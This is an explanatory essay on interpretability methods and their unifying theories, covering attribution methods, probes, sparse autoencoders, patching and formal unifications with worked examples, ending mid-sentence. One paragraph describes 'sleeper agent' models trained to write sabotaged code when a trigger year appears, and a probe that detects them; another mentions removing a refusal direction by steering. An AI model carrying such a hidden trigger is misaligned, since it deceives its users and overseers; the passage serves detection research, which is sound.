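# Common theoretical foundations of interpretability methods, and how to test them

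## What interpretability methods do and what they could have in common

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple steps. The settings of those steps are called weights, and training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. A large model has billions of weights, so nobody can find out what it has learned just by reading them.

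Researchers have built dozens of methods for studying what is inside a model. The methods come from fields including computer vision, computational linguistics, game theory and neuroscience. Their outputs take different forms, and two methods applied to the same model often produce different explanations of it. Whether the methods share a foundation matters to anyone who has to decide which explanation to believe.

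### Inputs, activations and outputs

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word in a sentence. Each pixel or word is an input variable. An image classifier produces a score for each category, such as "bird" or "car", and a language model produces a score for each word that could come next. Many methods pick one of these scores and treat the whole network as a function f from the input variables to that score.

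The layers connect the input to the output. A typical layer takes numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called its activations. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, attention heads and MLPs do most of the computation. Attention heads move information from one word's position to another, and MLPs transform the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers that later layers take as input.

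The activations at a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in this space, with the property more strongly present the further the point lies in that direction. Single numbers (the network's "neurons") often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions even though single numbers would be easier to study.

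The hard part of interpretability is working out what a model's activations mean. A researcher with a copy of the model can record every activation and overwrite any of them during a run, which a neuroscientist can't do with the neurons in a brain.

### The main families of methods

Attribution methods score input variables, training examples or internal components by how much each contributed to an output. They usually score input variables, so the result for a photograph is a map of which pixels counted towards "bird". Many need a baseline, a reference value that stands for a missing input variable, because most networks cannot run with part of their input missing. Zero is a common choice. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for input variables into seven families. It also shows nine popular methods applied to the same picture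 of a bird, and the nine maps differ a good deal.

A probe is a simple model, often logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, to test whether a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher records its activations on many sentences, labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, trains the probe on some of the words, and checks how well it predicts the labels of the rest. High accuracy is evidence that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, because later layers may not depend on it.

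Probes find only the properties that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which usually has several times more entries than the activations have dimensions. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original list of activations, ĥ the rewritten one, and z records how strongly each dictionary entry takes part. The first term punishes inaccurate rewriting. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Afterwards a person, or another language model, looks at the texts on which an entry is most active and gives the entry a name. The idea is older than its use on language models. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field decomposed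 natural images in much this way and found that the pieces resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to.

Activation patching means replacing an activation with one from another run and observing how the output changes. Suppose a language model is given "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the key to" and correctly rates "Anna" as more likely than "Tom" to come next. A researcher runs the model on a version in which Anna gives the key and saves the output of one attention head. They then rerun the original sentence with the saved output in place of that head's own, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the model's margin for "Anna" over "Tom" shrinks sharply, that head carried something the answer depended on. The head's score is the margin in the original run minus the margin in the patched run.

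Researchers look for a circuit by patching many components and the connections between them, then discarding those that make little difference. The circuit is the subset of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out a behaviour. A well-known small example completes repeated sequences, such as by predicting C after A B C A B. In a transformer with two layers of attention heads, a head in the first layer writes information about each item into the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. A head in the second layer uses the final B to find that position and predict C.

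Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between a model's average activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. Adding the resulting direction to the activations, or removing it from them, strongly affects how often the model refuses. This gives control over the behaviour and some evidence that the direction is related to refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because an edit can change behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

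### Five attribution methods on one small function

When methods disagree about a large network, one might blame the network's complexity and suppose that each method makes its own errors. A function small enough to work through by hand shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁²x₂

at the input (1, 2), with the baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 + 1·2 = 3, and at the baseline it is 0, so there are 3 units of output to account for. Deng and colleagues give general formulas for the five methods below, and applying them here takes only school calculus.

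The gradient for each variable is the rate at which the output changes when that variable moves by a tiny amount and the other stays fixed. At this input, it is 1 + 2x₁x₂ = 5 for x₁ and x₁² = 1 for x₂.

Gradient×input multiplies each of those rates by the variable's distance from the baseline, which gives 5·1 = 5 and 1·2 = 2. These products would be the exact effects of moving each variable back to the baseline if the function were linear, but it isn't, so they are only approximations.

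Occlusion sets one variable to its baseline value, leaves the other unchanged and records the drop in output. Removing x₁ gives f(1, 2) − f(0, 2) = 3 − 0 = 3. Removing x₂ gives f(1, 2) − f(1, 0) = 3 − 1 = 2.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. To compute it, one starts at the baseline, switches the variables to their actual values one at a time, and credits each variable with the resulting change. The credit depends on the order, so one averages over all orders. If x₁ is switched first, it adds 1 and x₂ then adds 2. If x₂ is switched first, it adds nothing and x₁ then adds 3. The averages are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

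Integrated Gradients also goes from the baseline to the input, but along a straight line, changing both variables together. At a fraction t of the way, the point is (t, 2t) and the two gradients are 1 + 4t² and t². Their averages over the whole path are 7/3 and 1/3. Multiplying these by the changes in the two variables, 1 and 2, gives attributions of 7/3 and 2/3.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of scores | Equal to the output, 3? |
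| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 5 | 1 | 6 | no |
| Gradient×input | 5 | 2 | 7 | no |
| Occlusion | 3 | 2 | 5 | no |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 7/3 | 2/3 | 3 | yes |

Depending on the method, x₁ matters between one and a half and five times as much as x₂. All five methods rank x₁ first here, but their rankings can differ at other inputs. At (3, 1), the gradient gives 7 to x₁ and 9 to x₂, while occlusion gives 12 to x₁ and 9 to x₂, so the two methods rank the variables in opposite orders.

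The function is fully known and the arithmetic is exact. The methods disagree because of the term x₁²x₂, in which the two variables act jointly. Without it, all five methods would return 1 and 0 at the original input. Requiring the scores to add up to the output rules out three of the methods, but the remaining two still disagree.

If the five methods are versions of one method, their scores disagree because the versions differ, and researchers can at least argue openly about which version to choose. If they measure different things, all five may be correct, and the mistake is comparing them. Some of them may also measure nothing worth knowing. The same possibilities arise for probes, SAEs and circuits, where nobody can check the answer by hand.

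### A shared formula, a shared goal, a shared assumption

"Common foundation" can mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Methods may share a formula. A unification is a proof that several methods are special cases of one formula or objective. For example, occlusion and the Shapley value are both weighted sums of the changes in output from adding a variable to some set of others. Occlusion puts all the weight on the case where every other variable is already present, while the Shapley value spreads the weight over all cases. Their scores are still (3, 2) and (2, 1), so a unification need not bring methods closer to agreement, but it does show precisely where they differ.

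Methods may instead share an estimand, the exact quantity a method is meant to measure, even if they calculate it differently. For example, a researcher who wants to know how changing an activation affects the output can make the change and rerun the model, or estimate the effect from a gradient without rerunning it. The estimate may be poor, but the estimand is the same. Read literally, the gradient and occlusion scores in the table have different estimands, because the gradient score concerns a very small change to a variable and the occlusion score concerns its complete removal. On that reading, (5, 1) and (3, 2) do not contradict each other.

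Methods may also share an assumption about the model. Linear probes minimise errors on labelled examples, SAEs minimise errors in reconstructing activations, and steering along a difference of averages uses a simple subtraction. Yet all three treat features as directions in the space of activations, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. SAEs usually also rely on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat both hypotheses as unproven. They describe the first as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list cases in which networks store information along curves or in other shapes that no single direction captures. In such cases, all three methods can go wrong together.

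### What a method computes and why it succeeds

A theory of what a method computes is different from a theory of why it succeeds. Success here mostly means faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, which can conflict. Deng and colleagues organise their survey around a similar distinction, separating what methods have in common mathematically (unification), the reasons for thinking that a method gives a meaningful answer, and proofs about whether it meets stated standards.

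The gradient shows why the separation is needed. We know exactly what it computes, but it can still be a poor measure of an input's importance. For example, suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Large networks contain many flat regions like this one.

A theory of what a method computes can reveal a flaw in the method. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation modify the gradient to produce visually appealing maps meant to show which pixels matter. Nie and colleagues proved, for simplified image networks, that both methods approximately reconstruct the input image. The maps look right because they resemble that image, but they contain little information about how the network reached its decision.

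Conversely, a method can work even though its formula gives no reason to expect it to. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agents", language models that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, for instance to write secure code if the year was 2023 and sabotaged code if it was 2024. They averaged a model's activations on prompts in which it answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for prompts in which it answers no, and used the resulting direction as a detector. They built the detector without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet it ranks a random triggered input above a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that these models' activations with and without the trigger lie so far apart that many different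 directions would separate them. If they are right, the result depends more on these particular models than on the choice of method, and it might not carry over to a model whose bad behaviour arose in some other way.

### Four views

Researchers are still looking for a general foundation. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) proposes a procedure for deducing interpretability methods, starting from abstract properties and working down to how a model's parameters update in training. The paper expresses the hope that people will stop seeing the field as "an informal collection of methods", which is roughly how many see it now.

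There are four main views of what interpretability methods have in common. The first is that many of them are the same calculation with different settings, such as the choice of baseline or weights. The second is that they are all based on causality, and an explanation is a claim about how the output would change if something in the input or the network changed. The third is that each method is based on its own assumptions about how networks store information and can find only what fits those assumptions. The fourth is that the right method depends on the question asked, and that it is a mistake to look for one that suits every purpose.

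## The view that many attribution methods are one calculation with different settings

On this view, the five sets of scores for x₁ + x₁²x₂ come from one procedure run with five settings. The case for it rests on proofs about attribution methods for input variables. Most of the support comes from three papers, which define the common procedure differently.

### An explanation as a small model

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one prediction by switching off random parts of the input, recording the network's output each time, and fitting a linear function to the results. The coefficients of that function are the scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that several other methods produce explanations of the same form, even though they don't obviously fit anything. They proposed treating every explanation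 of a prediction as a model in its own right, one simple enough to read:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

Here zᵢ is 1 if input variable i has its actual value and 0 if it is missing, φᵢ is the variable's score, and φ₀ is the starting value when every variable is missing. A variable can also be a group of inputs, such as a patch of pixels in a photograph. Each method needs a rule for turning a pattern of ones and zeros back into a real input. For photographs, LIME replaces a missing patch with an average of the pixels around it.

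Lundberg and Lee placed six existing methods in this class. Three of them estimate Shapley values (Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence). The others are LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two start with the output and pass scores back through the network one layer at a time.

The form alone rules out very little, since any list of scores can serve as the φᵢ. The stronger claim comes from three requirements that Lundberg and Lee added:

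- Local accuracy: φ₀ and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a variable that is missing from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a variable contributes more, or the same, whichever other variables are present, its score does not fall.

They proved that only one set of scores, the Shapley values, satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. All six methods satisfy missingness, so any method in the class that gives other scores must violate local accuracy or consistency.

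LIME is one of the violators, and the proof shows how to repair it. LIME gives more weight to patterns that stay close to the original input, and its designers chose the weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the same regression return Shapley values. For a pattern with k of the M variables present, the weight is

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which means that the fit has to be exact when everything is missing and when everything is present. They called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

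The function x₁ + x₁²x₂ at (1, 2) has only four patterns, so the regression is easy to do by hand. The output is 0 with both variables missing, 1 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 3 with both. Fitting the first and last patterns exactly gives φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 3. The other two patterns have equal weight, so the regression minimizes (φ₁ − 1)² + φ₂² under those constraints. This gives φ₁ = 2 and φ₂ = 1, the same Shapley values we got by averaging over orders.

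### Three choices about removal

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) extended the argument to 26 methods. All of them measure what happens when input variables are removed, and the paper describes each method by three choices.

The first choice is how to remove a variable. F(S) is the model's output when only the variables in a set S are available. Occlusion sets the other variables to zero. Some methods replace them with a fixed default, such as grey pixels. Others substitute values from other examples in the dataset and average the outputs. A more demanding version averages only over values that are plausible given the variables still present. Some methods use a generative model to generate the missing values, and a few train a separate model for every set S.

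The next setting is the behaviour to examine, given as a number u(S) for every set S. This can be the prediction itself or its accuracy, measured on one example or averaged over a dataset. If accuracy is averaged over a dataset, the explanation concerns the model as a whole.

The last setting is how the method summarizes u. Twenty variables have more than a million subsets, so u has too many values to read directly. Occlusion reports u(all) − u(all except i) for each variable i. Other methods report the effect of adding i to the empty set, the Shapley average of that effect over all sets, or a small set of variables that keeps the output high.

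The table places three methods. A permutation test shuffles one variable's values across the dataset and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Remove one variable at a time |
| Kernel SHAP | Average over values from the dataset | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Average over values from the dataset | Loss over the dataset | Remove one variable at a time |

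Any two of these methods have exactly one choice in common. The three choices are independent, so a researcher can change one and keep the others. In their experiments, Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing existing choices. I think this is the best argument for calling the choices "settings", because the parts of loosely similar methods would not recombine this way.

However, different settings can give the same input different scores. We can again use x₁ + x₁²x₂ at (1, 2) and score x₂ by removing it alone. Occlusion sets x₂ to zero, which lowers the output from 3 to 1, so the score is 2. We could instead average the output over the values x₂ takes in the dataset. If x₂ is 0 in half the dataset and 4 in the other half, whatever x₁ is, the average is 1 + 2 = 3. This equals the original output, so the score is 0.

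Covert and colleagues consider some removal rules better than others. They proved that averaging over plausible values of the removed variables, given the variables still present, is the only rule that obeys the laws of probability for the actual distribution of the data. Several rules that need less computation approximate it under extra assumptions, such as that the variables are independent. But averaging this way can give credit to variables the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and x₂ is always twice x₁ in the data. Knowing either variable then reveals the other, so the Shapley value gives each half the credit. This split is reasonable as an account of which variables carry information about the output, but it is wrong about which variables the model uses.

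For the summary, Covert and colleagues found a tighter connection. The regression behind LIME, without its penalty for complexity, returns other known scores when only the weights change. On the running example, the results are:

| Patterns that count | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Known method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most one variable missing | 3 | 2 | Occlusion |
| At most one variable present | 1 | 0 | Adding each variable to nothing |
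| All patterns, equally | 2 | 1 | Banzhaf value |
| All patterns, with Shapley weights | 2 | 1 | Shapley value |

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages a variable's effect over all sets of the other variables. It matches the Shapley value here only because there are two variables. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), each variable has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/3.

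No additive function can fit all four patterns, since x₁ adds 1 on its own and 3 when x₂ is present. The methods disagree because they weight the patterns differently, and the weights determine which patterns the regression fits well.

The framework does not fully account for every attribution method. Covert and colleagues concede that two of the techniques it covers do not completely remove a variable. Blurring a photograph leaves large objects such as mountains visible, and LIME for tables draws replacement values that depend on the original value. They also list L2X and REAL-X, which make the same three choices but give different explanations because they train an auxiliary model differently. The framework also leaves out methods based on gradients, which make small changes to a variable instead of removing it.

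### Fitting a simple function near the input

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, brought gradient methods and removal methods under one objective. Their idea is that an explanation is a simple function g that behaves like the model f around the input x. In symbols, the explanation is

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

G is the set of simple functions from which g is chosen. For all eight methods in the paper, these are linear functions w·x, and the weights w are the scores. Adding a random perturbation ξ to x, or multiplying x by it, gives a nearby input x_ξ. The distribution Z of ξ defines the neighbourhood, the inputs on which g should resemble f. The loss ℓ measures how much g differs from f on these inputs, and the best g has the lowest average loss.

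Han and colleagues call a loss valid if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree at every perturbed input. They use two losses. Squared error compares the outputs of f and g. Gradient matching compares their slopes with respect to the perturbation:

ℓ = ‖∇_ξ f(x_ξ) − ∇_ξ g(x_ξ)‖²

Functions with equal slopes throughout a neighbourhood can still differ by a constant, so the second loss is valid only up to a constant.

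| Method | Perturbed input | Distribution of ξ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-LIME | x + ξ | Gaussian | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x + ξ | Gaussian | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | x + ξ | Gaussian, with its width shrinking to zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | ξx | One number, uniform from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient×input | ξx | One number, uniform from a to 1, with a approaching 1 | Gradient matching |
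| LIME | ξ ⊙ x | Ones and zeros, favouring patterns close to x | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | ξ ⊙ x | Ones and zeros, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | ξ ⊙ x | A single one, the rest zeros | Squared error |

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying variable by variable. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise instead of switching variables off.

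LIME, Kernel SHAP and C-LIME match the shared calculation mostly by definition, since they already fit a linear function. The gradient methods don't fit anything when they run, so showing that they match requires a derivation.

### Deriving SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

SmoothGrad is the easier of the two. The perturbed input is x + ξ, so the slope of f with respect to ξ is the ordinary gradient at that point, ∇f(x + ξ). The slope of a linear g is w everywhere. The average loss is therefore

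L(w) = E‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖²

Setting its derivative to zero gives

−2E[∇f(x + ξ) − w] = 0, and so w = E[∇f(x + ξ)]

This is the SmoothGrad score. As the noise shrinks, it approaches the gradient at x. For x₁ + x₁²x₂ at (1, 2), with independent noise of variance σ² on each variable, the scores are 5 and 1 + σ², and the gradient is (5, 1).

C-LIME uses the same neighbourhood but compares outputs. At the minimum of its loss, E[f(x + ξ)ξ] = σ²w. By Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, the left-hand side equals σ²E[∇f(x + ξ)], so w is again the average gradient. Agarwal and colleagues had already proved in another way that the two methods agree. The agreement holds in expectation, so the methods can still differ when each uses a limited number of samples.

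Integrated Gradients scales the input instead of adding to it. Give each variable its own factor, so that the perturbed input is (ξ₁x₁, …, ξ_d x_d). By the chain rule, the slope of f with respect to ξᵢ is xᵢ times ∂ᵢf, the gradient for variable i at the scaled input. Take g to be a linear function of the factors, w·ξ, whose slope with respect to ξᵢ is wᵢ. Now set all the factors to the same number t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average loss is

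L(w) = E Σᵢ (xᵢ ∂ᵢf(tx) − wᵢ)²

Each wᵢ appears in only one term, so the minimum is

wᵢ = xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(tx) dt

which is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. On the running example it gives 7/3 and 2/3, as before. If t lies between a and 1 and a approaches 1, only the gradient at x itself remains, and the result is gradient×input.

All the variables have to share one t. If each had its own random t, the average would run over a rectangle of inputs instead of a line, and the scores would be 2 and 2/3, which no longer add up to 3. The main table in Han and colleagues' paper correctly uses a single number, but the appendix proof writes ξ as a list.

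These derivations are correct, but results of this kind are easy to obtain, because the average of any quantity is also the value with the smallest mean squared distance from it. Every method that computes an average therefore minimises some squared loss. Lundberg and Lee use the same fact to explain why a regression can return Shapley values. The framework is useful because it specifies what each method averages and over which inputs, so a user can ask whether those are the inputs they care about.

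Occlusion is harder to describe this way. Its perturbations keep one variable and set the rest to zero, and fitting g to the model's output on them would give (1, 0) on the running example. To get occlusion's (3, 2), Han and colleagues instead fit g to the drop in output when only that variable is removed. Because g has one weight for each drop, it fits perfectly for every model, so a loss of zero is not evidence that g resembles f.

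### Weight or weight times input

Han and colleagues propose choosing among the methods by a principle they call model recovery. If the model is one of the simple functions in G, the method should return it exactly for some distribution of the method's type of noise. For example, if G contains the linear functions, a method that cannot explain a linear model by giving its weights fails this test.

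For the function f(x) = 3x at x = 10, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weight, 3. Integrated Gradients, gradient×input, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion return the weight times the input, 30.

This happens because the second group's loss evaluates g at ξ instead of at the scaled input, 10ξ. Scaling the input by ξ gives f(10ξ) = 30ξ. These methods compare this with g(ξ) = wξ, so the best match is w = 30. Comparing it with g(10ξ) = 10wξ would give w = 3. For added noise, both comparisons give the same w, because shifting a straight line's input does not change its slope.

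This change removes the final multiplication by the input, so Integrated Gradients becomes the average of the gradients along the path, and gradient×input becomes the gradient. Han and colleagues recommend the changed versions, or methods that add noise, for continuous data. They recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion for binary data. For discrete variables with more than two values, such as number of children, they find none of the eight methods suitable.

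Returning 30 is not obviously a failure. The model's output is 30 higher at x = 10 than at x = 0, and it rises by 3 for each unit of x. Both numbers are right, and anyone who knows x can convert one into the other unless x is zero. The methods estimate different quantities, and the principle is a preference for one of them.

Methods that switch variables off have a more serious problem with f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1. The output is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so a method that compares only those two inputs finds no effect, although the output reaches 1 halfway between them. Changing the loss does not help, because the neighbourhood still contains only those two inputs. Ordinary Integrated Gradients covers all the inputs in between, but it also returns 0 because the positive and negative slopes cancel.

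### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues proved that even if every explanation fits f in some neighbourhood, none can fit it well in all of them unless f is itself one of the simple functions. For each simple function in G, take its largest loss over all inputs, and let d(f, G) be the smallest of these values. If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G), however small ε is.

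To prove this, let x_adv be the input where g* has its largest loss, and let the new neighbourhood be the inputs on the straight line from x to x_adv. This neighbourhood contains x_adv, so the largest loss of g* there is its largest loss anywhere. That loss is at least d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the smallest maximum loss any simple function can achieve.

For example, take f(x) = x² for inputs between 0 and 1, and explain it around x = 0.5 with the tangent line x − 1/4. The error is (x − 0.5)², which is tiny near 0.5 but reaches 1/4 at x = 1. The best single line for the whole range, x − 1/8, is never off by more than 1/8, so the tangent's error exceeds the guaranteed 1/8 if the neighbourhood stretches from 0.5 to 1.

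The theorem rules out looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood, but beyond that it is close to a restatement of the fact that a line cannot match a curve everywhere. The neighbourhood where an explanation does badly may reach far from the input being explained and contain inputs that never occur in practice. The bound concerns the single worst input, so the average loss, which the methods minimise, may remain small. The theorem also concerns one fixed explanation, whereas a user who changes the neighbourhood can fit a new one. It does not show that all methods are equally good, because it would still hold if one method beat another in every neighbourhood that any user cares about.

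The main result of *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) is that an explanation of a single prediction gives no tangible information about a model as complex as a neural network, unless one also assumes that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. In Han and colleagues' terms, a list of weights means little without the neighbourhood and the size of the loss within it, but users of attribution methods usually receive only the weights.

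In Han and colleagues' framework, methods disagree because each fits the model in a different neighbourhood or with a different loss, and each can be accurate in its own domain. Deng and colleagues assume that only one attribution can be truly faithful, so they conclude from the same disagreements that some methods must be unfaithful. A proof that the methods share an objective cannot settle this, because it does not show whether one neighbourhood is the right one.

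### The methods that do not fit

Han and colleagues leave out several popular methods. They exclude guided backpropagation and deconvolution because Nie and colleagues proved that these methods mostly reconstruct the input. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a late layer's activations and gradients, and cite Srinivas and Fleuret for the claim that such maps can be independent of the model.

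DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fall outside this framework for another reason. They pass scores back through the layers using their own rules, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. An approximation of f depends only on f, so no choice of neighbourhood or loss can reproduce a method that also depends on how the network computes f.

The last methods on the list report the size of a gradient without its sign. They can be written as minimising a loss, but Han and colleagues reject that loss as invalid because it can never recover a negative weight. They apply the validity requirement a little unevenly. On continuous inputs, the losses that yield Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion are also invalid, since they can reach zero when g and f differ. Han and colleagues say that LIME's use of on-off inputs to approximate a continuous model "is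 not true function approximation", but they still count LIME among the eight.

The exclusions look stranger beside the paper from 2017, in which DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation were two of the six methods unified. There is no contradiction, because the additive form restricts only the shape of an explanation, while the later framework restricts what the explanation approximates. But it does mean that the word "unified" covers different sets of methods in different papers:

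| Method | Among the six of Lundberg and Lee | Among the 26 of Covert and colleagues | Among the eight of Han and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes |
| Permutation test | no | yes | no |
| Integrated Gradients | no | no | yes |
| DeepLIFT | yes | no | no |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | no |
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no |

A looser formula can cover more methods. Deng and colleagues group guided backpropagation with the gradient and SmoothGrad as "modified" gradients, and Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients. This works because they don't specify the modification or the way of averaging. They still need seven families, although they also review work that re-derives methods from different families as ways of dividing up the same effects.

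The claim that many attribution methods are one calculation is therefore true within particular groups, where a user can identify exactly which setting causes two methods to disagree. The evidence does not support one calculation behind all of them. Han and colleagues' framework covers both gradient-based and removal-based methods, but only those that depend on the model's outputs and not on its internal workings, and it applies looser criteria to some of these than to others.

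## Methods as different ways of dividing the same effects

Han and colleagues described each method by the inputs over which it fits the model. Another kind of unification splits the model's output into a list of effects and describes each method by how much of each effect it credits to each input variable. On this account, the methods all divide the same effects and differ only in how they allocate them among the variables.

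The idea comes from cooperative game theory. The input variables are the players, and the total they share is the change in output between the baseline and the actual input.

### The axioms behind the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee singled out the Shapley value with three requirements. Game theorists have another set of four:

- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two models, a variable's score is the sum of its scores in the two.
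- Dummy: a variable that adds the same amount whichever other variables are present gets exactly that amount.
- Symmetry: two variables that add the same amount in every situation get the same score.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the change in output.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. To prove this, suppose each variable is either present or at its baseline. Any model is then a constant plus a sum of pieces, one for each nonempty set S of variables. The piece for S equals a fixed amount when every variable in S is present and zero otherwise. By linearity, we can score each piece separately and add up the scores. Variables outside S get zero by the dummy axiom, those inside get equal shares by symmetry, and the shares add up to the whole piece by efficiency. Each variable in S therefore gets 1/|S| of the piece, where |S| is the number of variables in S.

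The amount that each piece pays has a name, the Harsanyi dividend. It is what the variables in S add together beyond what smaller groups of them already account for:

H(S) = sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · F(T)

F(T) is the output when only the variables in T are present. For x₁ + x₁²x₂ at (1, 2), the dividends are 1 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2 for the pair. Splitting the pair's dividend equally gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 1, which are the Shapley values from before.

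As Deng and colleagues explain in their 2025 survey, the Banzhaf value keeps the Shapley value's linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms but replaces efficiency with 2-efficiency. Under 2-efficiency, if two variables are merged so that they are always present or absent together, the merged variable's score must equal the sum of the two original scores.

In the earlier example x₁x₂x₃, each variable has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Merging two of them produces a variable with a value of 1/2, the sum of their values, as 2-efficiency requires. But the three original values add up to only 3/4 of the output. The Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to the full output, but the merged variable has a Shapley value of 1/2 rather than 2/3. So a user who computes Shapley values for the patches of a photograph can't expect each patch's value to equal the sum of its pixels' values.

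### Cutting the variables into smaller players

The Shapley value treats a variable as either present or absent. The Aumann–Shapley value extends this to variables that can be present to any degree, and it coincides with Integrated Gradients.

To see why, cut the change in each variable into n equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. A variable's score is then the sum of the Shapley values of its steps. For the running example, this gives x₁ a score of 7/3 − 1/(3n):

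| Steps per variable | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Shapley value) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 13/6 | 5/6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Infinitely many (Integrated Gradients) | 7/3 | 2/3 |

With many small steps, a random order almost always advances both variables at about the same rate. The route from the baseline to the input therefore stays close to the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses.

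Deng and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as the only method that satisfies the four axioms and implementation invariance, which requires networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. This can't be right as stated, because the Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs, so it also satisfies implementation invariance, yet it gives different scores from Integrated Gradients.

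A requirement that does separate Integrated Gradients from the Shapley value is that, when a model depends only on the sum of its variables, every unit of every variable should receive the same attribution. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes 9 to x₁ and 18 to x₂, which is 9 per unit for both. The Shapley value attributes 10 to x₁ and 17 to x₂, which is 10 per unit of x₁ and 8.5 per unit of x₂. Anyone who accepts the requirement has a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients.

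### Taylor interactions

Unlike most attribution methods, the Shapley and Banzhaf values were designed to divide joint effects. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) argued in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that fourteen attribution methods divide the same effects, even though most were not designed to.

Their tool is the Taylor expansion, which rewrites a smooth function as a polynomial using its derivatives at one point. They expand the model at the baseline b, so each term has the form

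c · (x₁ − b₁)^κ₁ · … · (xₙ − bₙ)^κₙ

where the exponents κ are whole numbers. A term that contains only one variable is an independent effect of that variable. A term that contains several is an interaction between them, and it vanishes if any one of them returns to its baseline.

Let ψ(i) be the sum of all terms that contain only variable i, and let J(S) be the sum of all terms that contain exactly the variables in S. Then

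f(x) = f(b) + Σᵢ ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)

where the last sum runs over sets of two or more variables. Deng and colleagues proved that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend of S, so derivatives at the baseline and on-off comparisons lead to the same interactions. The Taylor version is finer, because one J(S) can contain many terms with different exponents, and a method may divide each of them differently.

Every score then takes the form

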